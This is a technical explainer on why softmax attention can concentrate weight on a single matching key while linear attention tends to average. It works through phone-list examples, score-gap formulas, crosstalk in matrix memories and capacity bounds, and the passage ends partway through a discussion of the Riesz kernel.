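# Sharp recall in softmax attention and averaging in linear attention

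## Attention, linear attention and in-context learning

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text when it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Attention is the central component of the Transformer, the neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced and that most large language models still follow. The standard form, softmax attention, compares every new token with all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of computation on long prompts. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) proposed linear attention, which needs less computation and compresses the past into a matrix of fixed size. Its descendants now make up most of the layers in several openly released model families. According to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), both Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear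 have three linear layers for every softmax layer.

Designs that use less compute than softmax attention perform about as well on general language tests, but they do worse when a task depends on finding one particular fact in the prompt. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison of models with up to 7 billion parameters that shows this pattern.

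### Looking up a name

A phone list has three names, Ana, Ben and Carla, with a number beside each. Someone who wants Ben's number looks for "Ben" among the names and reads the number beside it. In attention terms, the name being looked up is the query, the names on the list are the keys and the phone numbers are the values.

A model does this with vectors, using three learned matrices to turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The score of a key is its inner product with the query, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For vectors of equal length, the score is highest when they point in the same direction.

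An exact lookup would return the value with the highest score and ignore the rest. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) treats softmax attention as a smoothed version of that lookup, in which every weight stays above zero. The smoothing makes the operation differentiable, which training by gradient descent requires. For the query qₜ at position t, the output is

oₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d)

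where the sums run over all positions up to t and d is the number of entries in a key. The exponential makes every weight positive and the division makes the weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

The factor 1/√d controls the size of the scores. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that if the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the inner product of a query and a key has variance d, and dividing by √d makes the variance 1. The factor is an inverse temperature, a number that multiplies all scores before the softmax. Raising it moves weight towards the highest-scoring key, which gets nearly all the weight if its score is far enough above the others.

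### Removing the exponential

The exponential also makes softmax attention expensive. It binds each query to each key in a way that does not come apart, as Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, point out, so every new query has to go through all the old keys again. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced it with a similarity that does come apart. They passed the query and the key separately through a function φ, the feature map, and took the inner product φ(q)·φ(k) of the results. The query then appears as the same factor in every term of the sum, and can move outside it:

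Σᵢ (φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ)) vᵢ = (Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ)ᵀ φ(qₜ)

The sum on the right no longer contains the query. It is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per entry of a value, and it has the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand. The denominator regroups in the same way and leaves a vector, the running total of the φ(kᵢ). Without the feature map and the denominator, linear attention comes down to two short formulas:

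Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ (update)

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ (read-out)

The matrix S is the state. The product kₜvₜᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of the key times the b-th entry of the value. Storing Ben's number means adding one such matrix to the state, and retrieving it means multiplying the state by Ben's query. Expanding that multiplication gives Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ, which is again a weighted sum of values, with the score itself as the weight. Regrouping the sum doesn't change its result, so whatever linear attention lacks compared with softmax attention comes from removing the exponential.

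In the phone list example, linear attention writes all the entries on top of one another on a single sheet. If Ben's key overlaps with someone else's, looking up his number also returns part of that person's number, an effect called crosstalk.

The exponential has an exact feature map, but with infinitely many features. Mongaras and Larson derive them from the Taylor series, exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 and so on. For keys with d entries, the term of order n needs its own state with dⁿ rows. When d is 128, that means 128 rows at first order, 16,384 at second and about two million at third. Raw linear attention uses only the first-order term. A model can stop at second order, but by the count of Katharopoulos and colleagues, this takes fewer operations than softmax attention only on prompts longer than d² tokens, here 16,384.

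### Versions of linear attention

Researchers use the name "linear attention" for several different formulas, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

The raw version uses the score itself as the weight, so weights can be negative and need not have a fixed sum. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, analyse this version, and most recent architectures build on it. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, leave out the denominator because later work found that it made training unstable.

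Katharopoulos and colleagues kept the denominator and used a feature map whose outputs are always positive. Their map, elu(x) + 1, turns each positive entry x into x + 1 and each negative entry x into eˣ. The weights are then positive and add to 1, as in softmax attention.

Theorists often prefer "1 + score", the first two terms of the Taylor series. It still fits in a fixed-size memory, since the extra 1 only adds a running total of the values. Duranthon and colleagues use this form because, with the plain score, the gradient at a random starting point is zero in the directions that matter, so learning starts slowly. They reserve the name "linear attention" for this form and call the feature-map version "kernelized attention". Their form has no denominator, so its total weight changes with the length of the prompt, and they proved that its predictions get worse when that length varies.

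The difference appears even in the list of three names. Suppose the keys are orthonormal, say (1,0,0) for Ana, (0,1,0) for Ben and (0,0,1) for Carla, and the query equals Ben's key. Then Ben has a score of 1 and the others have scores of 0.

| Version | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, inverse temperature 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Raw score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
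| elu + 1, normalised | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1 + score | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The raw score looks perfect here only because three keys fit at right angles in three dimensions. A fourth key would have to overlap with at least one of them. The normalised version blurs the lookup even with ideal keys, because adding 1 to every entry makes vectors at right angles point in similar directions. Ben's key becomes (1,2,1) and Ana's becomes (2,1,1). Making the query ten times as long raises Ben's softmax weight above 0.999. With elu + 1, his weight stays below one half however long the query gets.

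### Memory and computing costs

To generate text, a softmax layer has to store the key and value of every earlier token in a key-value cache, while a linear layer stores only its state.

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained models with eight heads per layer. The heads are copies of the attention operation that run side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. Each head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers, so a layer stores 131,072 numbers at any prompt length. A softmax layer of the same shape adds 2,048 numbers to its cache for every token. Its cache is therefore as large as the linear layer's state after 64 tokens, and 64 times as large at 4,096 tokens, the length of the training contexts.

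In large models the cache takes up a lot of memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts it at 16.8 GB for Llama-3-8B and 66.1 GB for Llama-3.1-405B at a context of 128,000 tokens. Hybrid models, which combine linear layers with some softmax layers, need a smaller cache. Qwen3.6-27B has 48 linear layers and 16 softmax layers, and *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates a cache of 8 GiB for a sequence of about 128,000 tokens. If all 64 layers used softmax attention of the same shape, the cache would be 32 GiB. On short prompts, a hybrid's fixed-size states take up more memory than its cache.

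Processing a prompt of N tokens takes a number of operations proportional to N² with softmax attention and to N with linear attention. During generation, the computation for each new token grows with the number of preceding tokens in softmax attention but stays constant in linear attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 4,000 times on very long sequences.

Wang and colleagues note that a state of finite size can hold only a limited amount of information. Because the plain update is also meant to store every key-value pair equally well, performance can decline as the sequence grows. Later designs let old entries fade or use the delta rule, which corrects what is already stored under a key before writing to it.

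### In-context learning and induction heads

In-context learning means using examples or facts in the prompt to answer a query, without changing the model's learned parameters. (Attention weights are not learned parameters, and they differ for every prompt.) *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) defines in-context learning similarly, as acquiring and applying new associations from the input alone. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly, to mean that predictions improve further into a text, and measures it by comparing a model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th.

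The simplest case is associative recall, which means returning the value that followed a given key earlier in the prompt. In the sequence A 2 B 8 C 4 B?, the right answer is 8. This is the same task as the phone list, with letters for names and digits for numbers. Since the pairs are random, nothing the model memorised in training can help. Ordinary text contains the same task. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Hakuna Matata", which a model can complete when "Hakuna" appears again if the full phrase occurred earlier in the passage. The paper also introduced multi-query associative recall (MQAR), a synthetic test that requires recalling several stored values in one sequence. Earlier tests required only one, and architectures that did worse than attention on real text had passed them perfectly.

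Recall is more complicated in a real model than in the phone list because B and 8 are separate tokens, each with its own key and value, so a query that matched B would retrieve B rather than 8. Olsson and colleagues describe how two heads in successive layers solve this problem. The head in the earlier layer copies into each token some information about the token before it, so 8 now includes the information that B preceded it. At the final B, the head in the later layer, called the induction head, forms a query for that information, attends to 8 and raises the score of 8 as the next token.

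Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour, so researchers can look for them in models of any size. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must increase that token's probability as the output. In small attention-only models, disabling these heads greatly reduced in-context learning. In large models, the evidence that they account for most in-context learning is correlational.

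The two-layer arrangement is not strictly necessary. When Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang add information about the previous token to the input by hand, a single layer is enough. Lindqvist and Orvieto's linear models have a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it, which serves the same purpose.

### Right answers from diffuse attention

Recall often works without one-hot attention, in which the token 8 gets a weight near 1 and every other token gets a weight near 0, because attention affects the answer only indirectly. After the last layer, another matrix turns the output vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the model can pick the word with the highest logit.

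For the prompt A 2 B 8 C 4 B?, the elu + 1 weights from the table give logits of about 0.38 for 8 and 0.31 for both 2 and 4, assuming each digit's value vector contributes only to that digit's logit. The answer is still correct, even though most of the attention goes to the wrong entries. Without scaling, these logits give 8 a probability of only 35% among the three digits. If the final matrix multiplies them by 100, the probability rises above 99%, while the attention weights stay the same. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang prove a similar result for raw linear attention. In their noiseless task, the logit of the right word is a learned scale times the number of times it followed the query word in the prompt, and all other logits are zero, so the probability of the right word approaches 1 as the scale grows.

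Picking the highest logit does not always give the right answer, however. If the list is instead A 2 B 8 C 2 B?, both wrong entries support the digit 2. With the elu + 1 weights, 2 gets about 0.62 against 0.38 for 8, so the model answers wrongly. Softmax at inverse temperature 1 still gets it right, with 0.58 for 8, although its attention is far from one-hot. The sharpness a task requires therefore depends on the number of competing entries and on whether their contributions add up.

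A model can fail at recall because its attention weights are not concentrated enough, because its state lacks the capacity to hold that many pairs and still tell them apart, or because training has not taught it to use that capacity. These are separate problems, and a low test score does not identify which one is responsible. Sharp weights matter most when the model does not choose among words after the attention layer. If the required output is itself a number, as in regression, a blend of three phone numbers stays a blend and usually matches no number on the list.

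## One softmax lookup among a thousand keys

In the list of three names, Ben's score was 1 higher than the others', and softmax gave him 0.58 of the weight. With the same lead in a list of a thousand names, he would get less than 0.003, because the other 999 names would each get a small weight and together take up nearly all of the total.

Suppose a prompt contains N keys. The matching key has score s + D and each of the other N − 1 keys has score s, with the factor 1/√d already included. D is the score gap, and the softmax weight on the match is

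w = exp(s + D) / (exp(s + D) + (N − 1)·exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−D))

The common score s cancels, so only the gap matters. For N = 1,000 the formula gives:

| Score gap D | Weight on the match, relative to one competitor | Weight on the match | Weight on the other 999 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 7 | 1,097 times | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 0.96 | 0.04 |
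| 12 | 162,755 times | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At a gap of 2 the match beats every competitor by a factor of seven and still has less than 1% of the total. Solving the formula for D gives the gap that a target weight w requires:

D = ln(N − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

For a weight of one half, the second term is zero, so the gap has to be ln 999, or about 6.9. A weight of 0.9 requires a gap of 9.1, which is 2.2 more. Multiplying the number of keys by ten adds 2.3 to the required gap, whatever the target weight, so a weight of 0.9 among a million keys requires a gap of 16.

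Real competitors have unequal scores, but the formula still bounds the match's weight. Setting D to the match's lead over the strongest competitor gives the lower bound, and setting it to the lead over the weakest gives the upper bound.

### The same keys in linear attention

Now suppose each key's weight is 1 plus its cosine with the query, divided by the sum of these values over all thousand keys. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for vectors at right angles. If one key matches the query perfectly and the other 999 are orthogonal to it, the match contributes 2 to the sum and each other key contributes 1. The match therefore gets a weight of 2/1001, or about 0.002, just under twice its weight in a plain average. The 999 keys need not be orthogonal to one another, so this can happen in any dimension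 above one, and it is a separate issue from how many pairs a matrix of a given size can hold.

Softmax at inverse temperature 1 does hardly better on these cosines, where the gap is 1 and the weight on the match is 0.0027. But softmax can get sharper. The logarithm of the ratio between two softmax weights is q·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d, which is proportional to the length of the query, so doubling the query doubles every log-ratio. If a gap of 7 doubles to 14, the weight on the match rises from 0.52 to 0.999. A model can learn to widen the gap by enlarging the matrices that produce its queries and keys. It has to enlarge them because, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, the size of those matrices and the lengths of the token vectors together limit how far apart the scores can be.

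In normalised linear attention, lengthening the query often leaves the weights unchanged. This happens when the feature map is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, is homogeneous because φ(2q) = 2φ(q). Doubling the query therefore doubles every weight before normalisation and also doubles their sum, so the factor cancels. The map elu + 1 is not homogeneous, so its weights depend on the query's length, but only slightly. With a thousand orthonormal keys, each with a single entry of 1, the weight on the match approaches 2/1001 as the query grows, the same figure as before.

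Han, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Divide*, turn this cancellation into a general result about which queries attention can distinguish. An attention function is injective if different queries always produce different weights. Softmax attention is injective as long as the differences between keys span the whole space, because the log-ratios of the weights give the query's inner product with every difference between keys, and those inner products determine the query. Normalised linear attention is not injective for any continuous feature map φ with as many outputs as inputs. Its weights depend only on the direction of φ(q), and directions have one dimension fewer than queries, so some different queries must share the same weights. With ReLU, all queries that point in the same direction have the same weights.

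Han and colleagues looked for such collisions in DeiT-T, a small image classifier, and counted two sets of weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.001 in length. Almost no image produced a collision with softmax, while many produced more than 32 with linear attention. When they deliberately made softmax non-injective by first passing each query through a rectified and length-normalised map, ImageNet test accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.6%. That map erases the size of every negative entry as well as the query's length, so the drop may not be due to length alone.

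Injectivity is also a weaker property than sharpness. Two queries can have different weights that are both nearly flat.

### Exponential growth and normalisation

The exponential in softmax, rather than the division, concentrates weight on the match, because the division leaves the ratio between any two weights unchanged. If the weight is instead 1 + score, without dividing by lengths, and the match scores D while the other N − 1 keys score 0, the match's normalised weight is (1 + D)/(N + D). At D = 10 and N = 1,000 this is 0.011, against 0.96 for softmax. To give the match a weight of one half, the linear version needs a gap of 998 between the scores, where softmax needs 6.9. For a weight of 0.9, it needs 8,990 where softmax needs 9.1. The required gap grows in proportion to N for the linear version and to log N for softmax.

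Normalisation keeps the output an average of the values, so its size does not depend on the length of the prompt. But every added key reduces the weight on the matching key. Without normalisation, the matching key's weight stays the same as the prompt grows, but the total weight on the other keys still increases.

Han and colleagues make the weights add up to 1 without dividing by the sum. They subtract the mean score from every score and then add 1/N. This removes any constant that all the scores share, such as the 1 in 1 + cosine, so in the example above the match gets a weight of exactly 1 and the other keys get 0. When other keys overlap with the query, crosstalk returns, and the weights can be negative. The change still raised linear attention's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.8% in the image classifier Swin-T with ReLU features. After the researchers also added a term for neighbouring image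 patches, accuracy reached 82.5%, above the 81.3% of the original softmax model. Image classification evidently does not depend on one-hot lookups the way recalling a phone number does. Researchers have also tested the exponential and the normalisation separately in single-location regression, a task in which one token decides the answer.

### Longer prompts flatten softmax

The required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, slowly but without limit. A head that has learned a gap of 10 puts 0.96 of its weight on the match among 1,000 keys, 0.69 among 10,000 and 0.18 among 100,000. Even when the cache stores every key exactly, softmax can spread its weight too evenly across them.

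Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion and prove it unavoidable under broad conditions. If all scores lie within a range of width δ, no weight among n keys can exceed exp(δ)/n, which goes to zero as n grows. In a Transformer with a finite vocabulary, the inputs come from a finite set and every layer is continuous, so the scores are bounded however long the prompt is. Every head that attends to the whole prompt must therefore disperse as the prompt grows.

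The theorem does not give the length at which dispersion sets in, so the paper also reports the spread of scores in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 across heads in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. By the formula above, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give at most 7% of its weight to any one of 4,000 tokens, even if all the others have the lowest score. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which would allow one key among 2.6 million to receive half the weight. The average head therefore already disperses at ordinary lengths, while a few heads could stay sharp on very long prompts.

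A model with a single attention head was trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16, then tested on bigger sets. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on 16 items to 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Raising the trained model's inverse temperature without limit would put all the weight on the item with the highest score, but on large sets that is not always the right item. A milder correction, which raises the inverse temperature according to how spread out the weights are, improved accuracy only to 57.7% on 1,024 items and 14.0% on 16,384.

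### Temperatures that follow the length

Since the required gap grows with log N, a model can compensate by multiplying its scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies them by s·log n, where n is the number of keys so far and s is a number that each head learns. The exponential of a score z then becomes n^(sz), and the weight on the match is about 1/(1 + n^(1 − sD)). As the prompt grows, this weight approaches 1 if the gap D is larger than 1/s and 0 if it is smaller, so the required gap no longer grows with the length of the prompt.

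Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm by training a model with a separate learnable factor for every context length and finding that the factors closely followed log n. Nakanishi then tested whether models with 162 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, could retrieve a seven-digit number from longer texts. The scaled version still retrieved it at about ten times the training length, but the standard Transformer failed beyond short contexts. In the example Nakanishi examined at 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best head put almost no weight on the number. The test also changed the models' position encoding without retraining, which hurt the standard model badly and may explain part of the gap. Switching an already trained model to the new formula gave only some of the benefit.

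In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the logarithm from a model in which all tokens are equally similar to one another. Each token has an inner product of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, so the gap is 1 − ρ. With an inverse temperature of γ·log n, the behaviour changes abruptly at γ = 1/(1 − ρ), where the scaled gap equals log n. Below this value, the weights are nearly uniform and the tokens move towards their common average. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so too much sharpening stops the layer from passing information between tokens.

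Other theories give different growth rates for the inverse temperature. If the scores are independent and Gaussian, the gap between the highest of n scores and the average grows as √(log n). This widening gap itself gives the top key more weight, so the inverse temperature needs to grow only as √(log n). YaRN, a widely used method for extending context windows, in effect uses (log n)².

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting competitors. For every distance t below the top score, they count the keys within that distance, take the logarithm of the count and divide by t. The largest such ratio sets the critical inverse temperature. With N − 1 equal competitors at gap D, the ratio is ln N / D. For a thousand keys and a gap of 7, this is 0.99, which fits the table, where an inverse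 temperature of 1 puts about half the weight on the match. Other arrangements of scores give other rates, and log n is the special case of a constant gap.

Hayase and Karakida tested this on two models by fitting inverse temperatures of the form (log n)^ξ. Qwen-7B-Chat, run beyond its training length, predicted text best with ξ between 2 and 2.5. A GPT model with 124 million parameters that learned its own temperatures settled on ξ between 0.35 and 0.46, although the experiment was modelled on the one that led Nakanishi to ξ = 1. The exponents computed from the attention scores alone were 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for GPT, so the theory correctly predicts which model has the larger exponent and roughly how large each one is. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) similarly finds that the critical temperature depends on how densely keys cluster around the query.

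### Exact zeros

Softmax disperses because no weight can reach zero. Instead of using an exponential, sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing τ so that the weights add up to 1. If all competitors have the same score and the match scores at least 1 higher, the match gets a weight of exactly 1 and the others get 0, however many there are. Entmax is a family of functions that runs from softmax to sparsemax. Its common middle setting, 1.5-entmax, needs a gap of at least 2 for the same result.

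The table below compares the three approaches for a gap of 10. The second row uses scores multiplied by log N / log 1,000, so it matches ordinary softmax at 1,000 keys.

| Weight on the match | 1,000 keys | 10,000 keys | 100,000 keys | 1,000,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Softmax, length-scaled | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

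Exact zeros make training harder because the score of a key with zero weight receives no gradient. Sparsemax also needs all the scores to find its threshold, so unlike linear attention, it cannot replace the cache with a fixed-size state.

The measured benefit is modest. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, found that models trained with entmax had an advantage at four and eight times the training length, but at 16 and 32 times the confidence intervals for that advantage included zero. They also analysed a simpler way to get zeros, keeping only the k largest softmax weights and rescaling them. Their theory and a controlled experiment both showed that this helps when one token holds the answer and the others are noise, and hurts when the task calls for an average over many tokens. On real tasks with an already trained model, however, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable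 whether the model kept all the weights or only the k largest.

### How concentrated real heads are

Many attention heads in trained language models concentrate their weight on a few tokens rather than a single one. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021) finds that in most heads of the language model RoBERTa, fewer than ten tokens on average hold half of the weight. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that a small number of the 4,000 tokens in a context hold 75% of the weight, especially in deeper layers.

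Averages like these hide large differences between heads. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) compares retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in the prompt, at a context of 64,000 tokens. One head places 90% of its attention weight on 21 tokens, while another spreads the same share over 24,621. The heads rank in the same order at other context lengths, which suggests that how concentrated the attention is depends on the head and not on the text.

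The result also depends on what one counts. Yang and Li counted the weights larger than a tenth of a head's largest weight and typically found 1 to 7 in concentrated heads, and 12 to 19 in the more diffuse heads of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS at the longest contexts. Such a count is a poor guide to where most of the total weight lies, because thousands of tiny weights can outweigh a few large ones. For independent Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, the number of clearly large weights grows only with log N, yet 90% of the weight is spread over 61% of all tokens, even when the largest weights are counted first.

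A large weight may also have nothing to do with retrieval. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so even a head with no relevant token to retrieve has to distribute its full weight, and much of it commonly goes to an attention sink, often the first token of the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found 60% of the total weight on sinks. About half of the rest went to the current token and the 64 before it, and 18% to content words further back. Only a few heads stood out at predicting the next word by copying from an earlier occurrence of the current one, and most of these were in layers 15 to 22. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, show that the first token contributes little to a head's output despite its large weight, because its value vector points against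 those of the other tokens. Including sinks in a measurement therefore makes heads look better at selecting information than they are.

Training can produce sharp weights that the task does not need. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a reduced model with one set of scores and one matrix of values, in which flat and one-hot weights can solve the task equally well. They proved that training the scores and values together by gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, drives the weights towards one-hot. A token whose value is slightly more useful at the start gets more weight, its value then improves faster, and its lead grows. Without softmax, training the same model does not favour a single token in this way. On a task that requires an induction head, their softmax Transformer developed an attention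 sink, while versions with unnormalised linear or sigmoid attention did not. A one-hot pattern in a trained head is therefore weak evidence that the task required one.

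## The same lookup from a fixed-size matrix

In the list of three names, raw linear attention looked up Ben's number exactly, while softmax left some weight on Ana and Carla. The lookup was exact because the keys were orthonormal, meaning each had length 1 and any two were at right angles. Raw linear attention blends values only when keys overlap.

Suppose a head has added N key-value pairs to its state, S = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ, and the query then equals one of the keys, kⱼ. The read-out is

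Sᵀkⱼ = (kⱼ·kⱼ)vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, call the first term the signal and the sum (the crosstalk) the noise. With orthonormal keys, kⱼ·kⱼ is 1 and every other inner product is 0, so the output is exactly vⱼ. With 64 such keys, softmax at inverse temperature 1 would put only 0.04 of its weight on the matching key. Some proofs about in-context recall assume orthonormal embeddings, so they start from this case of exact recall.

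This kind of matrix memory is much older than the Transformer. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. Its weakness is limited capacity, since a d-dimensional space holds at most d mutually orthogonal keys.

### Three keys in a plane

The smallest example has three keys in two dimensions. Let k₁, k₂ and k₃ have length 1 and point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, so that k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0.5, 0.87) and k₃ = (−0.5, 0.87). The inner product is 0.5 between neighbours and −0.5 between k₁ and k₃.

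| Query | Raw linear read-out | Softmax weights on v₁, v₂, v₃ at inverse temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | v₁ + 0.5v₂ − 0.5v₃ | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 |
| k₂ | 0.5v₁ + v₂ + 0.5v₃ | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 |
| k₃ | −0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ + v₃ | 0.000, 0.007, 0.993 |

If the three values are 10, 20 and 30, the query k₁ should return 10. Softmax attention returns 10.07 and linear attention returns 5.

If the values are orthonormal vectors that stand for words, linear attention does better. For the query k₁, the three values score 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so a decoder that picks the best match correctly chooses v₁. It also gets the other two queries right. Errors can still add up, as in the list A 2 B 8 C 2. If k₁ and k₃ hold the same word, the query k₂ produces a tie between that word and the right one.

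No other matrix would make all three read-outs exact. The key k₂ is the sum of k₁ and k₃, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so the output for k₂ always equals the output for k₁ plus the output for k₃. Three independent values cannot satisfy that equation. If the memory held only k₁ and k₂, an exact matrix would exist, because neither key is a multiple of the other. Adding up the products kᵢvᵢᵀ does not produce that matrix, but the delta rule moves the state towards it.

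### Crosstalk between random keys

In higher dimensions, averages are easier to work with. Suppose the keys are random unit vectors in d dimensions and the values are orthonormal. The energy of the crosstalk (its squared length) is then the sum of the squared inner products (kᵢ·kⱼ)² over the other N − 1 keys.

The squared inner products of a unit vector with the d coordinate axes add up to 1. If the vector's direction is random, each has the same average, 1/d, and so does its squared inner product with any fixed unit vector. The expected crosstalk energy is therefore (N − 1)/d, compared with a signal energy of 1. With 128 dimensions, the expected crosstalk energy is 0.09 for 13 stored pairs, 1 for 129 and 7.8 for 1,000.

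Zhong and colleagues reach nearly the same result for keys and values with independent Gaussian entries, where the noise-to-signal ratio is about N/d. They repeat the calculation with the exponential weights of softmax, dividing the scores by √d as usual, and find a ratio of about N/exp(2(√d − 1)). For 1,000 pairs and 64 dimensions, the ratio is 15.6 for linear attention and 0.0008 for softmax. To keep the noise constant as N increases, the key dimension must grow in proportion to N for linear attention, but only as (log N)² for softmax. Both calculations assume that the query exactly equals the stored key.

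Placing the keys more carefully than at random helps only a little. The matrix of all N² inner products between the keys has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to N. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared inner products, and its minimum is N²/d, reached when d eigenvalues each equal N/d. Subtracting the N products of keys with themselves and dividing by N leaves an average crosstalk energy of at least N/d − 1. Abdulla and colleagues write this limit as N ≤ d(1 + ε²), where ε² is the average crosstalk energy, and note that it holds for any encoder that produces the keys. For 1,000 keys in 128 dimensions, the best arrangement lowers the energy from 7.8 to 6.8. The three keys in the plane reach the minimum, since each query has a crosstalk energy of 0.25 + 0.25 = 3/2 − 1.

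Keys in practice can overlap more than random ones. Abdulla and colleagues note that sentence encoders are designed to give related facts similar keys, which lets a memory match a paraphrase but also increases crosstalk. The embeddings also share a large common component that dominates the crosstalk unless one subtracts the mean. If each pair among 1,000 keys had an inner product of 0.3, the crosstalk energy would be 90 in any dimension.

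### A limit set by the number of features

A feature map that produces more features than the key has entries makes more room in the matrix. Rux, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) prove how much this can help in *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity*. They consider N keys and N queries, one for each key, and write the normalised attention weights as a matrix with one row per query. This attention matrix is the identity if each query's weight is entirely on its own key. They define capacity as the largest N for which some choice of keys and queries brings the attention matrix arbitrarily close to the identity, measured by the sum of the squared differences between entries.

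Suppose the feature map has L outputs. The matrix of weights before normalisation is the product of an N × L matrix of query features and an L × N matrix of key features, so its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most L. Normalisation divides each row by a number, which cannot raise the rank. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared distance from a matrix to the nearest one of rank at most L is the sum of the squares of all but its L largest singular values. The identity has N singular values, all equal to 1, so when N is larger than L, the squared error is at least N − L and cannot approach zero. The capacity is therefore at most L.

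With 128 keys and 64 features, the total squared error is at least 64, an average of 0.5 per query. ReLU features reach this bound when the keys are the 64 coordinate directions, with two tokens assigned to each. Every query then puts half its weight on the right token and half on the wrong one, and each of these errors of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error. In the phone list example, 128 people would share 64 lines, and each lookup would return the average of two numbers.

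Rux and colleagues state the theorem for normalised attention, but the rank argument also holds for the raw version, however the model writes to its state. When N queries read the same state, their outputs are the product of an N × L matrix and a state with L rows, so they have rank at most L. If the N values are orthonormal, the total squared error is again at least N − L. The delta rule can reduce the error, but not below this bound.

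For softmax, the capacity is infinite as long as the keys have two or more dimensions. To show this, one can use N different points on a circle of radius r as both keys and queries. The matching key scores r², and every other key scores r² times the cosine of the angle between it and the query. The gaps between the matching score and the others are proportional to r², so the attention matrix approaches the identity as r grows, for any N. The vectors must be long, however. With 128 equally spaced keys, neighbours are 2.8 degrees apart, and giving each match 0.99 of the weight requires a radius of about 66.

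This construction fails in one dimension. The score is the product of two numbers, so for any query, either the largest or the smallest key scores at least as high as every key between them.

### Why infinitely many features are not enough

The exponential has infinitely many features, so the rank bound does not apply to it. Having infinitely many features does not by itself explain the exponential's infinite capacity. Rux and colleagues give a counterexample, the Riesz kernel, which also needs infinitely many features but has a capacity of 2. For a query s and a key t, both single numbers, it gives the weight |s| + |t| − |s − t| + ε, where ε is a small positive constant.

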